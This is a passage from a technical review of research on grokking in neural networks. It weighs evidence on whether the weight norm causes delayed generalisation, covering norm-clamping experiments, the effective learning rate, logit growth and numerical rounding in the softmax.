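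The group also predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalise. They trained networks on the full addition table, then continued training on a small part of it. Below a certain dataset size, test accuracy dropped from near-perfect to near zero, an effect they call ungrokking. This critical size was almost the same for every strength of weight decay, again as predicted. Stronger decay normally leaves smaller weights, so the result suggests that the amount of data, rather than the final norm, determined whether these networks generalised. Below the critical size, the memorising solution has the smaller weights, so on this theory the norm could fall along with test accuracy.

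Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be evenly matched, so the theory allows the network to settle on a mixture but doesn't require it. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least 6 of the 200 networks ended with clearly partial generalisation, one of them at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

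These results support the claim that the general solution is more efficient, but the norm is still part of the explanation, because efficiency is defined in terms of the norm and weight decay acts through it. The theory conflicts only with the claim that the norm must reach some value before the network generalises. It also leaves the timing largely unexplained. Varma and colleagues list as open questions why general circuits develop slowly and why grokking time rises so steeply as data become scarce. They accept *Omnigrok*'s finding that large initial weights delay generalisation on ordinary datasets, though they expect the delay in modular arithmetic to have a different cause. The order of events does not show whether the norm is a cause or a by-product either, since Nanda and colleagues saw the norm fall over the same steps in which the Fourier circuit formed.

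### Generalisation while the norm rises

One clear case of grokking with a rising weight norm is enough to refute the claim that the norm has to fall before a network generalises. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports such cases in modular addition and subtraction, where networks trained with Adam and no weight decay grokked while their weight norm rose continuously.

There is similar evidence from outside arithmetic. In *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, Golechha (2024) reported grokking outside the range of weight norms in which the theory predicted it. According to Truong and colleagues' summary in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, his cases include handwritten digits and film reviews, and some networks grokked without weight decay as their norms increased.

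These cases are also a problem for the circuit efficiency explanation, which relies on weight decay to favour the more efficient circuit. Varma and colleagues concede that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself slightly favours efficient solutions, which would add to the effect of weight decay and explain why grokking is slower, but still possible, without it.

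Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, went further by replacing the usual penalty with others. The $\ell_1$ penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, favours solutions in which many weights are zero. The nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, favours matrices built from a few simple patterns. With either penalty, a small network trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 memorised first and generalised later. Under the $\ell_1$ penalty, the ordinary weight norm rose even as the network generalised.

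A problem with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct weights are $(1,0)$, and the only training example requires $2a_1+a_2=2$. Gradient descent from zero first reaches $(0.8,0.4)$, which is the perfect fit with the smallest ordinary ($\ell_2$) norm but is wrong on most new inputs. An $\ell_1$ penalty then moves the weights along the line of perfect fits to approximately $(1,0)$. The $\ell_1$ norm falls from 1.2 to 1, while the ordinary norm rises from 0.89 to 1. Weight decay would instead keep the network at the wrong answer indefinitely. With learning rate $\eta$ and a weak $\ell_1$ penalty of strength $\beta$, the move to the correct weights takes about $1/(\eta\beta)$ steps.

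Notsawo and colleagues prove a general version. If the training loss is well behaved near the starting point, and the learning rate $\eta$ and penalty strength $\beta$ are small enough, the network first fits its training data while its weights stay close to their starting values. The penalty then takes on the order of $1/(\eta\beta)$ further steps to bring the weights close to the perfect fit with the smallest penalty. Whether this improves test performance depends on which kind of solution the penalty favours. When a linear model was trained to recover sparse vectors, weight decay alone produced an abrupt change in test error but did not lead to generalisation. With more layers, the model could find sparse solutions without any explicit penalty.

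The theorem also weakens an argument that the weight norm controls the timing of grokking. *Omnigrok* reported an inverse relation between grokking time and weight decay strength, but the same relation holds for other penalties, including some under which the weight norm rises. This relation is therefore evidence of a slow drift among solutions that all fit the training data, whether or not the norm shrinks.

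Defenders of the norm can reply that its absolute size is the wrong measure when there is no weight decay. Larger weights can raise the logits without changing any answer, so a network can become more economical while its weights grow, if its margin increases faster than that growth alone would explain. This reply fits the theory of margin maximisation, but those who make it must drop the claim that the measured norm has to fall. Truong and colleagues also drop that claim, and limit the norm's causal role to settings in which it sets the scale of the network's function. They expect the norm's influence to weaken or vanish when training favours another property, such as sparsity.

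Grokking therefore does not always require the weight norm to decrease. A decrease may still be necessary in some settings, such as when networks start with very large weights and train with ordinary weight decay.

### The norm as an indicator

Even if the norm need not fall, it can reliably mark when a network is about to generalise within one setting, but there is no universal value that networks must reach. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* proposes that networks grok on reaching a common threshold norm, whatever their activation function. In the MLP runs of Truong and colleagues, however, the norm at which networks learned modular addition was about 49, 55 and 63 for decay strengths of 3, 1 and 0.3. It also rose from 42 to 67 as the prime increased from 29 to 97. With the prime, architecture and decay fixed, it varied by only 1–2% across training fractions from 30% to 65%.

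Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, compared the norm with a measure of internal structure. They collected the network's last internal vectors for 512 training examples and measured how the variation among them was spread across directions. If $p_k$ is the share of the variance along the $k$th principal direction and $d$ is the length of the vectors, the normalised spectral entropy is

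$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

The entropy equals 1 when the variance is spread evenly over all directions and 0 when it lies along one. In ten runs on addition modulo 97, the entropy had fallen from about 0.78 to an average of 0.61 when the models generalised. Over 1,436 checkpoints before generalisation, the gap between the current entropy and its eventual threshold explained 51% of the variance in the remaining training time, while the weight norm explained 7%. Some checkpoints had nearly the same norm but very different entropies and test accuracies.

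This comparison is somewhat biased against the norm. In these runs the norm rose during memorisation and then levelled off, and a quantity that hardly changes cannot predict much. This pattern is also hard to reconcile with the same group's delay law, which requires the norm to fall between memorisation and generalisation. Both studies trained one-layer transformers with the same prime, learning rate and decay strength, but the delay-law runs used half the addition table and the entropy runs used a fifth. The paper's statistics also need care, because it reports a correlation of −0.248 between norm and entropy with a 95% confidence interval from −0.049 to 0.050, which does not contain the estimate.

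The weight norm may also be a poor indicator of late losses of generalisation. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), Prakash and Martin trained networks for so long that some lost the ability to generalise after acquiring it. They switched off weight decay to see how the optimiser alone changed the norm. According to Truong and colleagues' summary, the collapse came after about ten million steps, and the competing measures, including the weight norm, did not capture it. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) also follows the norm in runs without weight decay.

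A defender of the norm theory could answer that it concerns runs in which weight decay limits the weights. Without decay, the weight norm could grow past the range in which the network generalises well, which would fit the U-shaped test loss in *Omnigrok*. This explanation requires the norm at the collapse to lie above the range in which the same network had generalised. If it fell within that range, the norm would not distinguish generalisation from collapse.

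### Networks with equal norms

A stricter test is whether two networks with the same norm generalise at the same time. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, ran this test with sparse subnetworks. They trained a network until it grokked, removed its smallest weights, reset the rest to their initial values and trained again. This subnetwork, which they call a grokked ticket, improved on test examples almost as soon as on training examples.

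Removing weights also lowers the initial norm, so the subnetwork was compared with two controls. Each was the full network with all its initial weights scaled down, one to match the subnetwork's ordinary norm and the other to match its $\ell_1$ norm. Both controls generalised much later than the sparse subnetwork. Sparsity alone did not explain the difference either, because subnetworks chosen at initialisation by three standard pruning methods did worse than the full network. Subnetworks taken from checkpoints before the original network had generalised did not reach full test accuracy.

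This refutes the claim that a small initial norm is enough for fast generalisation, but it is weaker evidence about the norm's role later in training. The researchers matched the norms only at the start, and all the networks later converged to similar, ordinary norms as their test accuracy rose. The choice of which weights to keep also carried useful information from a network that had already solved the task, which an ordinary network does not have.

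Minegishi and colleagues also started from a network that had memorised its training data and improved it by choosing which weights to remove, without adjusting the rest. Mean test accuracy reached 92% by epoch 2,000, compared with 100% for ordinary training with weight decay. They count this as generalisation through structure alone. But removing a weight is equivalent to setting it to zero, so the norm of the pruned network fell here too.

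*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) describes a control that matches the norm throughout training. The researchers added a loss that encouraged internal representations to reflect the true structure of the task. Although this raised the total norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150, one run with the loss generalised at 2,000 epochs, the fastest in the study and 2.75 times as fast as the same seed without it. Other runs with the loss stalled. The researchers recorded the norm at every epoch and imposed the same sequence on training without the extra loss, using the same initial weights and data. None of the 15 matched networks generalised within the training budget.

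The matched runs show that a large norm did not cause the speed-up. Imposing a large norm on ordinary training did serious harm, which the extra loss evidently made up for, partly by keeping the logits moderate. The experiment therefore suggests that the norm affects the length of the delay but is not its only cause.

Truong and colleagues also matched norms in their spectral-entropy study. They tried to stop the entropy from falling by blending 90% of each example's last internal vector with 10% of another example's before computing the loss. In another condition, they kept the blending and rescaled the weights to follow the norm of the ordinary runs.

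| Condition | Runs that generalised within 50,000 steps | Mean grokking time of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| Blending | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| Blending with matched norm | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

With the same norm as ordinary training, the blended networks took 8,304 steps longer to grok. Counting the two failures as 50,000 steps each raises the difference to about 10,100. So the norm alone did not determine the timing. Truong and colleagues conclude that the fall in entropy is the main driver, but blending also mixes information from the wrong example into every prediction, which could slow learning regardless of entropy. Their MLP results show that low entropy is not enough to cause grokking either, since entropy fell in those networks without any grokking.

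The table also contains some evidence for the norm account. The networks in the two blended conditions differed in norm, and those with the matched norm took about 3,200 steps longer on average. This is at most a hint that the norm affects speed, because the groups were small and unequal, and rescaling the weights at every step may itself have an effect.

### Exchanging norms between training runs

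Any set of weights $\theta$ can be written as $\theta=ru$, where $r$ is the norm and $u$ is the unit vector giving the direction. In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) used this to combine one network's direction with another's norm. He trained one-layer transformers from different random seeds on addition and multiplication modulo 59, paused training before they generalised, combined them in pairs, and resumed training. Each task had ten pairs, and no seed appeared in more than one pair.

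Truong first tested which solution the combined network would learn. Networks that solve the same task usually rely on different Fourier frequencies, so he compared the frequencies in the final embedding with those of the two original networks. In all 40 combinations, they were closer to those of the network that had supplied the direction. With a random direction at the same angle from the first network, the result did not consistently resemble either network, so the effect depended on what the second network had learned. Changing the norm alone did not change which solution emerged.

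The norm had a moderate effect on the timing. Giving one network another's norm moved its grokking time, on average, about 30% of the way towards the other network's. For example, if the first network would have generalised after 2,000 steps and the second after 4,000, giving the first the second's norm would delay it to roughly 2,600. The shift was in the expected direction in 19 of 20 pairs, but in no pair was it close to the full difference between the two networks' grokking times. The effect disappeared when Truong changed the norm of only one group of layers.

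He also moved the direction gradually from one network's to the other's, holding the norm fixed. The final solution switched abruptly instead of blending. For addition, networks with large norms switched 24–30% of the way along and networks with small norms 64–89% of the way, and multiplication showed a similar separation. Truong concludes that the norm governs how easily another direction can overwrite a network's solution. But the networks with small norms were also closer to generalising when he stopped them, and may have been harder to overwrite because their circuits were further developed. To separate the two explanations, he would have to repeat the gradual change with the same starting directions at different norms.

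The direction of the weights decides which solution the network learns and seems to account for most of the timing, but in this test the norm still has a measurable effect on speed. The test may underestimate that effect, because Truong changed the norm once and then let training continue freely. Truong and colleagues argue that an optimiser soon undoes a single change of norm, so the full effect appears only if the experimenter holds the norm in place. None of this supports the simplest version of the theory, in which fixing the norm is all a network needs. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Paper Summary: Omnigrok*, one of that paper's authors agreed that this sounded too simple to be true for every task.

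## Experiments that hold the weight norm fixed

If an optimiser soon undoes a one-off change to the weight norm, a test of the norm's effect has to keep the norm fixed. Two groups have done this by repeatedly rescaling the weights during training, and they explain the results differently. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, attribute their results to the effective learning rate, which is the size of each update relative to the size of the weights it changes. Truong and colleagues, in the clamp experiments mentioned earlier, conclude that the norm itself sets the grokking time. Rescaling the weights changes both quantities, and in a network without normalisation layers it also changes the logits.

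### The effective learning rate

For scale-invariant weights, only the direction of the weight vector affects what the network computes, so how fast the network can change depends on how far each update turns that vector. An update of length 0.1 at right angles to the weights turns a vector of length 1 by 5.7 degrees, but a vector of length 10 by 0.57 degrees.

To derive the effective learning rate, let $f$ be a loss for which $f(\alpha\theta)=f(\theta)$ for every positive $\alpha$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ gives

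$$\nabla f(\alpha\theta)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\nabla f(\theta),$$

so doubling the weights halves the gradient. Now write the weights as $\theta=ru$, where $r$ is their norm and $u$ is a vector of length one. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ is then

$$\theta-\eta\nabla f(\theta)=ru-\frac{\eta}{r}\nabla f(u)=r\left(u-\frac{\eta}{r^2}\nabla f(u)\right).$$

This turns the weights exactly as far as a step with learning rate $\eta/r^2$ would if their norm were 1. One factor of $r$ comes from the smaller gradient and the other from the longer weight vector.

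Adam and similar optimisers divide each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which removes the factor that comes from the gradient. Their update $v$ has roughly the same length whatever the norm, so a step is

$$\theta-\eta v=r\left(u-\frac{\eta}{r}v\right)$$

and the effective learning rate is $\eta/r$. Doubling the weights cuts the effective learning rate to a quarter under gradient descent and to a half under Adam.

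Scale invariance also makes the norm grow during training. Rescaling the weight vector does not change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, each step of gradient descent raises the squared norm from $r^2$ to $r^2+\eta^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$. Without weight decay, the effective learning rate therefore falls even when $\eta$ is constant. Weight decay keeps the effective learning rate higher by keeping the weights small. On this account, weight decay could speed up grokking even if small weights had no other advantage.

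These formulas are exact only for scale-invariant weights. In a network without normalisation layers, $\eta/r$ still describes how quickly the weights change direction, but the norm also affects the outputs.

### Rescaling the weights to their initial norm

Lyle and colleagues expected a large effective learning rate to cause grokking even if the weight norm never fell below its initial value. They tested this on transformers with one attention block and no layer normalisation, modelled on the network of Varma and colleagues. The networks trained on addition modulo 117 for up to a million steps, using 20% of the pairs (about 2,700). Almost all of them fitted the training set within about 1,000 steps.

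The group tried a range of learning rates and decay strengths, both with the norm free to change and with periodic rescaling to keep it near its initial value. The rescaling method they adapted returns each matrix to its own initial norm, which also preserves the relative norms of the layers.

The rescaled networks generalised quickly and consistently across random seeds. Networks whose norm could change did so only when weight decay was strong, and their results depended more on the learning rate than on the decay strength. Lyle and colleagues conclude that the effective learning rate, not the norm alone, causes grokking.

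The experiment is good evidence that the norm does not have to fall below its initial value. The learning rate's strong influence also counts against explaining grokking purely by shrinkage. If weight decay works as it does in AdamW, the shrinkage depends only on the product $\eta\lambda$, so under that explanation the learning rate and the decay strength should matter equally.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effective learning rate, because a network with a free norm and weak decay can end up with large weights, small relative updates and large logits together, and rescaling prevents all three. The conclusion also depends on the architecture, since rescaled networks failed to generalise when the group added layer normalisation.

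In this experiment, a test accuracy of about 20% may show only that a network has learned that $x+y$ equals $y+x$, which is enough to answer the test questions whose mirror images are in the training set. Some networks dropped below this level before grokking.

### Raising the learning rate late in training

When the norm is fixed, changing the learning rate changes the effective learning rate by the same factor. Lyle and colleagues used this to trigger grokking at a chosen time. They trained networks at a learning rate too low for grokking, in some cases for several hundred thousand steps, and then raised the rate. Raising it to 0.01 led to grokking, but raising it to 0.001 did not. These networks had layer normalisation, with weight decay on its gains.

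The researchers also recorded which ReLU units were active for each training example. The increase to 0.01 changed this pattern substantially and the increase to 0.001 did not, so the networks that generalised were those whose internal features had started to change.

A simplified calculation in the paper shows why the relative size of the updates matters. It treats the updates to a layer as random, with typical gradient size $\sigma$, and multiplies the layer's initial weights by $\alpha$. If the network is scale-invariant in those weights, one step turns a feature vector by an angle $\varphi$ that satisfies approximately

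$$\tan\varphi=\frac{\eta\sigma}{\alpha}.$$

Tripling the weights therefore cuts the angle to about a third. Real gradients are not random, however. Lyle and colleagues also accept that changing the features is not enough, because a network can move from one poor solution to another.

This is stronger evidence for the effective learning rate than the rescaling experiment, because raising $\eta$ leaves the current weights and logits unchanged and alters only the size of the next updates. It does not show that the effective learning rate explains why networks held at *different* norms generalise at different times.

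The same method helped image classifiers that were first trained on part of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, catch up with classifiers trained on all of it from the start. Results were mixed for agents learning Atari games.

### Clamping the norm at chosen values

Truong and colleagues varied the weight norm itself. Their main network was an MLP with an embedding, a hidden layer and a readout matrix that produces the logits. It learned addition modulo 59 from 40% of the addition table, with a weight decay of 1.

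In free training, the norm rose while the network memorised and then fell under weight decay, and the network grokked during the fall. The norm at grokking, about 54.6 for $p=59$, varied little between seeds and learning rates. The group calls it the critical norm, $W_c$, although the free runs alone cannot show whether reaching it causes grokking.

The group started the clamp at a step after memorisation but before generalisation. From then on, they multiplied all the weights by a common factor after every update to keep the total norm at exactly $\rho W_c$. They did not reset the optimiser's running averages. For each seed, all conditions had the same initial weights and training examples, and those with the same learning rate were identical until the clamp started.

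Sixteen seeds at each of four norms and four learning rates gave these median grokking times, in steps:

| Held norm | $\eta=0.001$ | $\eta=0.002$ | $\eta=0.004$ | $\eta=0.008$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 ($\rho=0.85$) | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 54.6 ($\rho=1.00$) | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 ($\rho=1.15$) | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 ($\rho=1.30$) | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

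Networks grokked at every norm, so $W_c$ is just the norm that free training happens to have reached by the time they generalise, not a threshold they have to reach. But the held norm had a large effect on the timing. At the lowest learning rate, networks at the highest norm took 19 times as long to grok as those at the lowest norm.

Training was limited to 30,000 steps, and at the highest norm a few networks did not generalise within that limit. In the table's cells for $\eta=0.001$ and $\eta=0.004$, only 12 to 14 of the 16 networks generalised. The paper calls these two medians mild underestimates, which suggests that they leave out the failures, since a median over all 16 networks would be unaffected. In runs of up to 160,000 steps at $\rho=1.30$, all 12 networks at each of two moduli generalised, the slowest in under 47,000 steps.

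The group had earlier reported, from runs limited to 20,000 steps, that a high norm prevents grokking. In the longer runs, a high norm only delayed grokking, at least up to 1.3 times the critical norm.

### How well an exponential fits

Truong and colleagues summarise the results with an exponential,

$$T_{\text{grok}}\propto e^{\alpha\rho},\qquad \alpha\approx7.5.$$

With this exponent, raising the held norm by a tenth of $W_c$ roughly doubles the grokking time. A finer sweep of ten norm levels at $p=59$ gave an exponent of 7.64 for $\rho$ between 0.85 and 1.25.

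The group then repeated the clamping experiment at five moduli. At the smallest, $p=31$, networks held at $\rho=0.85$ memorised but did not generalise within the budget, so the clamp can also be too low. The other four moduli, from 41 to 71, gave exponents of 7.9, 7.6, 7.4 and 7.1. Their confidence intervals overlapped, and the group fitted a shared exponent of 7.49.

The exponent varies more than this suggests. Fitting the three lower norms in the table above gives 7.3 at the lowest learning rate and between 8.7 and 9.0 at the other three rates, although the paper gives a single value of about 7.4 and describes the curves as nearly parallel. The apparent decline in the exponent as the modulus increases may also be real. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) repeats the clamping experiment at five moduli between 43 and 113. Multiplying its fitted slopes by the critical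 norms gives exponents of 7.6 at $p=59$ and 6.2 at $p=97$.

The shape of the curve is also hard to identify when the highest norm is only 1.5 times the lowest. At $\eta=0.001$, an exponential through the results for $\rho=0.85$ and $\rho=1.15$ predicts about 4,480 steps at $\rho=1$, and a power law through the same results predicts about 4,860. The measured median was 4,077, below both but closer to the exponential. In Truong's statistical comparison, the exponential did clearly better than the alternatives at four moduli and was almost tied with a power law at $p=43$. Neither paper derives the exponential from a theory of training.

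At high norms, the grokking time rises more slowly than the formula predicts. At $\rho=1.30$ it was about 70% of the predicted value for $p=59$ and 39% for $p=41$. The clamp paper gives the upper limit of the exponential range as $\rho=1.15$ in one place and $\rho=1.25$ in another.

Rounding errors may explain the slower rise. Truong reran two high-norm settings at $p=59$ in higher precision. At $\rho=1.15$, the grokking times agreed with those in ordinary precision. At $\rho=1.25$, networks grokked after about 25,000 steps in ordinary precision but had not grokked by step 60,000 in higher precision. Extending the exponential from the higher-precision result at $\rho=1.15$ would give only about 26,000 steps at $\rho=1.25$. Without rounding errors, the delay at high norms might therefore grow faster than exponentially. Truong leaves norms above 1.15 out of his later fits.

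### One-off changes and weaker weight decay

Setting the norm once to between 0.70 and 1.30 times $W_c$ and then releasing it had almost no effect, as the median grokking time varied by a factor of only 1.2. Holding the norm fixed at values from 0.90 to 1.15 times $W_c$, a narrower range, changed the median by a factor of 7.3. Starting with small weights and then training freely did not help either, because the norm soon returned to its usual level. Experiments that change only the initial norm therefore provide little evidence about the norm's influence later in training.

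Clamping the norm may also just have the same effect as changing the strength of weight decay. The group trained unclamped networks with decay strengths from 1 to 8 and compared their weight norm at grokking and the time they took to grok with those of the clamped networks. The networks clamped at low norms fell on the same curve as the unclamped ones, so the group does not claim that their speed-up differs from the effect of stronger decay.

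The paper does claim a separate effect for the high-norm clamps, because none of these free runs had such a large norm at grokking. However, the sweep left out decay strengths below 1. In the group's other free runs, networks with a decay of 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, almost exactly that of the clamp at $\rho=1.15$. Weak decay can therefore produce at least some of the norms that the paper describes as out of reach. A fair test would compare the grokking times of those free networks with the 13,426 steps of the clamped ones.

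The group did find such an overlap in sparse parity, where clamping the weight norm high had the same effect as weak weight decay. The learning rate also mattered more than in modular addition. Changing it fourfold changed the grokking time about fourfold but hardly changed the norm at grokking.

### Testing the effective learning rate against the clamp results

Truong and colleagues present the clamp as evidence against the view that the effective learning rate controls grokking. The published table supports their argument, at least for this MLP. With an Adam-like optimiser, moving from the lowest norm to the highest reduces the effective learning rate by a factor of 1.5 but increases the grokking time 19-fold.

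At a fixed norm, raising $\eta$ eightfold shortened grokking by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the norm (the paper's text gives about 2). If the grokking time depended only on $\eta/\lVert W\rVert$, the 1.5-fold range of norms should therefore have changed it by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3.

In the table, networks with norm 71.0 and learning rate 0.002 had an effective learning rate about 30% higher than networks with norm 46.4 and learning rate 0.001, but took more than 15 times as long.

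Lyle and colleagues could still be right that a network needs some minimum effective learning rate. Their late increases in that rate suggest that features hardly change below a certain level, and Truong and colleagues may have tested only rates above it, since every learning rate in their table led to grokking. In the same group's delay-law experiments, where the norm was free, cutting $\eta$ from 0.001 to 0.0001 made grokking take 57 times as long. A clamp experiment with learning rates well below 0.001 would test this explanation.

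### The clamp also changes the logits

Even with the effective learning rate ruled out as the main cause, the norm is not the only candidate, because changing the norm also changes the size of the logits. Multiplying all the weights by a factor $c$ multiplies the MLP's logits by roughly $c^3$, as in the earlier three-matrix example. This rule is approximate because of the biases and the GELU activation function. The weights are 1.53 times as large at the highest clamp as at the lowest, so the rule gives logits about 3.6 times as large. Truong measured logits at grokking that were 1.44 times as large at $\rho=1.15$ as at $\rho=1$ for $p=59$, and 1.36 times as large for $p=97$, whereas the rule gives 1.52.

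Larger logits lower the loss on training examples that the network already answers correctly, so finding a better solution reduces the loss by less. The longer delay at high norms might therefore come from the larger logits. The clamp cannot separate the two explanations. In Truong's later experiments, dividing the logits by a constant while holding the norm fixed also changed the grokking time considerably.

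The total norm is in any case an incomplete description of a network's size. Truong held it at the critical value and moved some of it from the embedding to the readout, or the other way round, leaving the hidden layer's share unchanged. For $p=97$, the results over 12 seeds were:

| Embedding norm | Readout norm | Product of the two | Median grokking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39.0 | 21.1 | 823 | 1,462 |
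| 34.5 | 27.9 | 963 | 1,950 |
| 29.3 | 33.3 | 976 | 1,975 |
| 22.9 | 38.0 | 870 | 1,538 |
| 13.8 | 42.1 | 581 | 1,150 |

All five settings have a total norm of 65.9, but their grokking times differ by a factor of up to 1.7. The ordinary split, in the middle row, is the slowest. For $p=59$ the factor was 2.2, although three of the 12 networks in the fastest setting did not generalise.

The grokking times follow the order of the products in the third column. The logits measured at grokking changed little and did not follow that product, although they should scale with it if everything else stays the same. Truong attributes the differences in timing to changes in how much the embedding can represent. Whether the logits or the embedding explain the timing, two networks with the same architecture, task and total norm can have clearly different grokking times.

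The comparison between the two groups' experiments is limited because Lyle and colleagues' method fixes the norm of each layer, whereas the clamp fixes only the total norm and lets it shift between layers. Truong and colleagues found that the layers' shares of the total drifted about as much under the clamp as in free training, and they did not test fixing each layer's norm separately.

### Grokking without a falling norm

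The clamp removes nearly all the shrinkage that weight decay causes. Let $v$ be the optimiser's update and $r$ the held norm. One step of AdamW followed by rescaling gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=r\,\frac{(1-\eta\lambda)\theta-\eta v}{\lVert(1-\eta\lambda)\theta-\eta v\rVert}
=r\,\frac{\theta-\frac{\eta}{1-\eta\lambda}v}{\left\lVert\theta-\frac{\eta}{1-\eta\lambda}v\right\rVert}.$$

The right-hand side is what the same clamp would produce with no weight decay and a slightly higher learning rate (0.1% higher at $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=1$). Weight decay therefore has almost no influence on the clamped weights, yet the networks still grok. The fall in norm that *Omnigrok* describes cannot be the only route to generalisation.

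Holding the norm fixed does not remove the shrinking effect of weight decay. Whenever an update would increase the norm, the clamp shrinks every weight by the same factor, as weight decay would, so any part of the solution that the gradient does not maintain still fades.

For this reason, the result does not refute the circuit-efficiency theory. In the earlier two-circuit example, the squared norm was $V=w_G^2+4w_M^2$ and the training logit was $w_G+w_M$, with $G$ for the general circuit and $M$ for the memorising one. If the clamp fixes $V$ at 4, a purely memorising network has a training logit of 1. The logit is highest, at 2.24, when $w_G\approx1.79$ and $w_M\approx0.45$. The network can therefore reduce its loss by shifting norm from the memorising circuit to the general one, and it will start to answer unseen examples correctly without any change in the total norm.

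Repeated rescaling might also slow learning in some way unrelated to the value of the norm. Truong and colleagues' networks held at $\rho=1$ grokked in about the same time as free ones, which counts against this, and Truong later ran a more direct test. He trained networks freely for 800 steps, by which point they had memorised, and continued each from the same state in four ways. The median delays from that point, over 12 seeds, were:

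| Treatment after step 800 | $p=59$ | $p=97$ |
|---|---|---|
| Norm lowered by a factor of 1.15 and held | 1,525 | 1,338 |
| Norm left free | 4,225 | 1,950 |
| Norm held at its current value | 7,200 | 6,600 |
| Norm raised by a factor of 1.15 and held | 24,162 | 21,600 |

The last two treatments use the same clamping procedure on the same networks, but the delay is about 3.3 times as long at the higher norm, so the procedure does not explain the effect. However, raising the norm enlarges the logits here too. For $p=59$, the free networks took 41% less time to generalise than those held at their current norm, and for $p=97$ they took 70% less. A falling norm speeds up grokking in these networks but is not necessary for it.

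*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* conjectures a threshold for grokking at 0.3 to 0.5 of the weight norm at memorisation. In Truong's experiments, the networks whose norm was raised had memorised at around step 175 for $p=59$. By step 800, weight decay alone could have reduced their norm to no less than about 54% of its value at memorisation, and raising the norm would have brought it back to about 62%. These networks then grokked without any further fall in norm. The conjecture may describe training in which the norm is free to change, but reaching the threshold is not a general requirement for grokking.

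### Related clamp experiments

The evidence for an exponential delay comes from one group's unreviewed preprints. The follow-up experiments are useful checks, but they share an author and a network design with the original. The group also reports such a delay in a small attention model without layer normalisation.

*At-Grok Is Not Converged*, another follow-up by the same author, reports that clamped MLPs at $\rho=1.00$ generalised only partly, whereas all 16 generalised at that level in the original experiment. The lower limit of the usable range may therefore depend on details of the setup.

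The closest outside check is Howe's *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, which used a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation on addition modulo 97. Networks with the weight norm clamped to a constant grokked a median of 8.6 times as fast as the baseline, and lower norms gave larger speed-ups. This matches the direction of the effect in the MLP. However, Howe clamped the norm to counteract the growth that his added loss causes. That loss can speed up grokking by itself, so the result does not isolate the effect of the norm.

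Howe's norm-matched runs, which had no added loss, all failed at high norms. A steep increase in delay would also explain this, but so would a much gentler one. The median baseline network needed 19,950 of the 50,000 epochs allowed, so a slowdown of just over 2.5-fold would have pushed a typical run past the limit.

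## Growing outputs, numerical failure and output scale

Clamping the weight norm also limits the logits. Without a clamp or weight decay, a network trained with cross-entropy tends to keep enlarging its logits long after it has fitted every training example. For an example with correct answer $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{k\neq y}e^{-(z_y-z_k)}\Big).$$

If the network answers correctly, every gap $z_y-z_k$ is positive. Multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 then widens every gap and lowers the loss without changing any answer, as in the earlier example with logits of 2, 0 and 0. In exact arithmetic the loss never reaches zero, so scaling the logits up always reduces it further. With mean squared error, by contrast, logits that grow past their targets raise the loss.

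Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this kind of progress naïve loss minimisation. Enlarging all the weights in proportion produces it in a homogeneous network, and enlarging the unembedding alone produces it in other networks. They trained MLPs and a one-layer transformer without weight decay and compared each update with the direction that only rescales the weights. The two became closely aligned soon after the networks had fitted their training data. In the output layers the cosine similarity reached 0.9, so about 80% of an update's squared length lay in the rescaling direction. On this account, generalisation comes late because most of each update makes the network more confident in the answers it already gives.

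### Rounding in the softmax

Logit growth can also stop learning altogether. Software usually subtracts the largest logit before computing the softmax, so the correct answer contributes $e^0=1$ to the sum and each competitor contributes $e^{-g}$, where $g$ is its gap. Float32, the usual number format, keeps 24 significant binary digits. The next number it can represent above 1 is $1+2^{-23}$, and anything less than halfway there rounds down to 1. A competing term therefore disappears when

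$$e^{-g}<2^{-24},\qquad\text{that is, when } g>24\ln2\approx16.6.$$

With two possible answers and a gap of 16, the competing term is about $1.1\times10^{-7}$ and the sum rounds to slightly more than 1. At a gap of 17, the term is $4.1\times10^{-8}$ and the sum rounds to exactly 1, so the computed loss is zero. Prieto and colleagues give the cut-off as $2^{-23}$, or a gap of 15.9, but terms between $2^{-24}$ and $2^{-23}$ round up and still raise the sum above 1. With 113 possible answers, the threshold also depends on the order of addition. If the computer first adds 112 equal competing terms together, then adds the 1, their total raises the sum above 1 up to a gap of about 21.4.

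The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of answer $c$ is $p_c-1$ if $c$ is correct and $p_c$ otherwise, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability. Once the correct answer's probability rounds to 1, the gradient for its logit is zero. The wrong answers still have tiny positive gradients, so the gradients no longer sum to zero across the answers, as they would in exact arithmetic.

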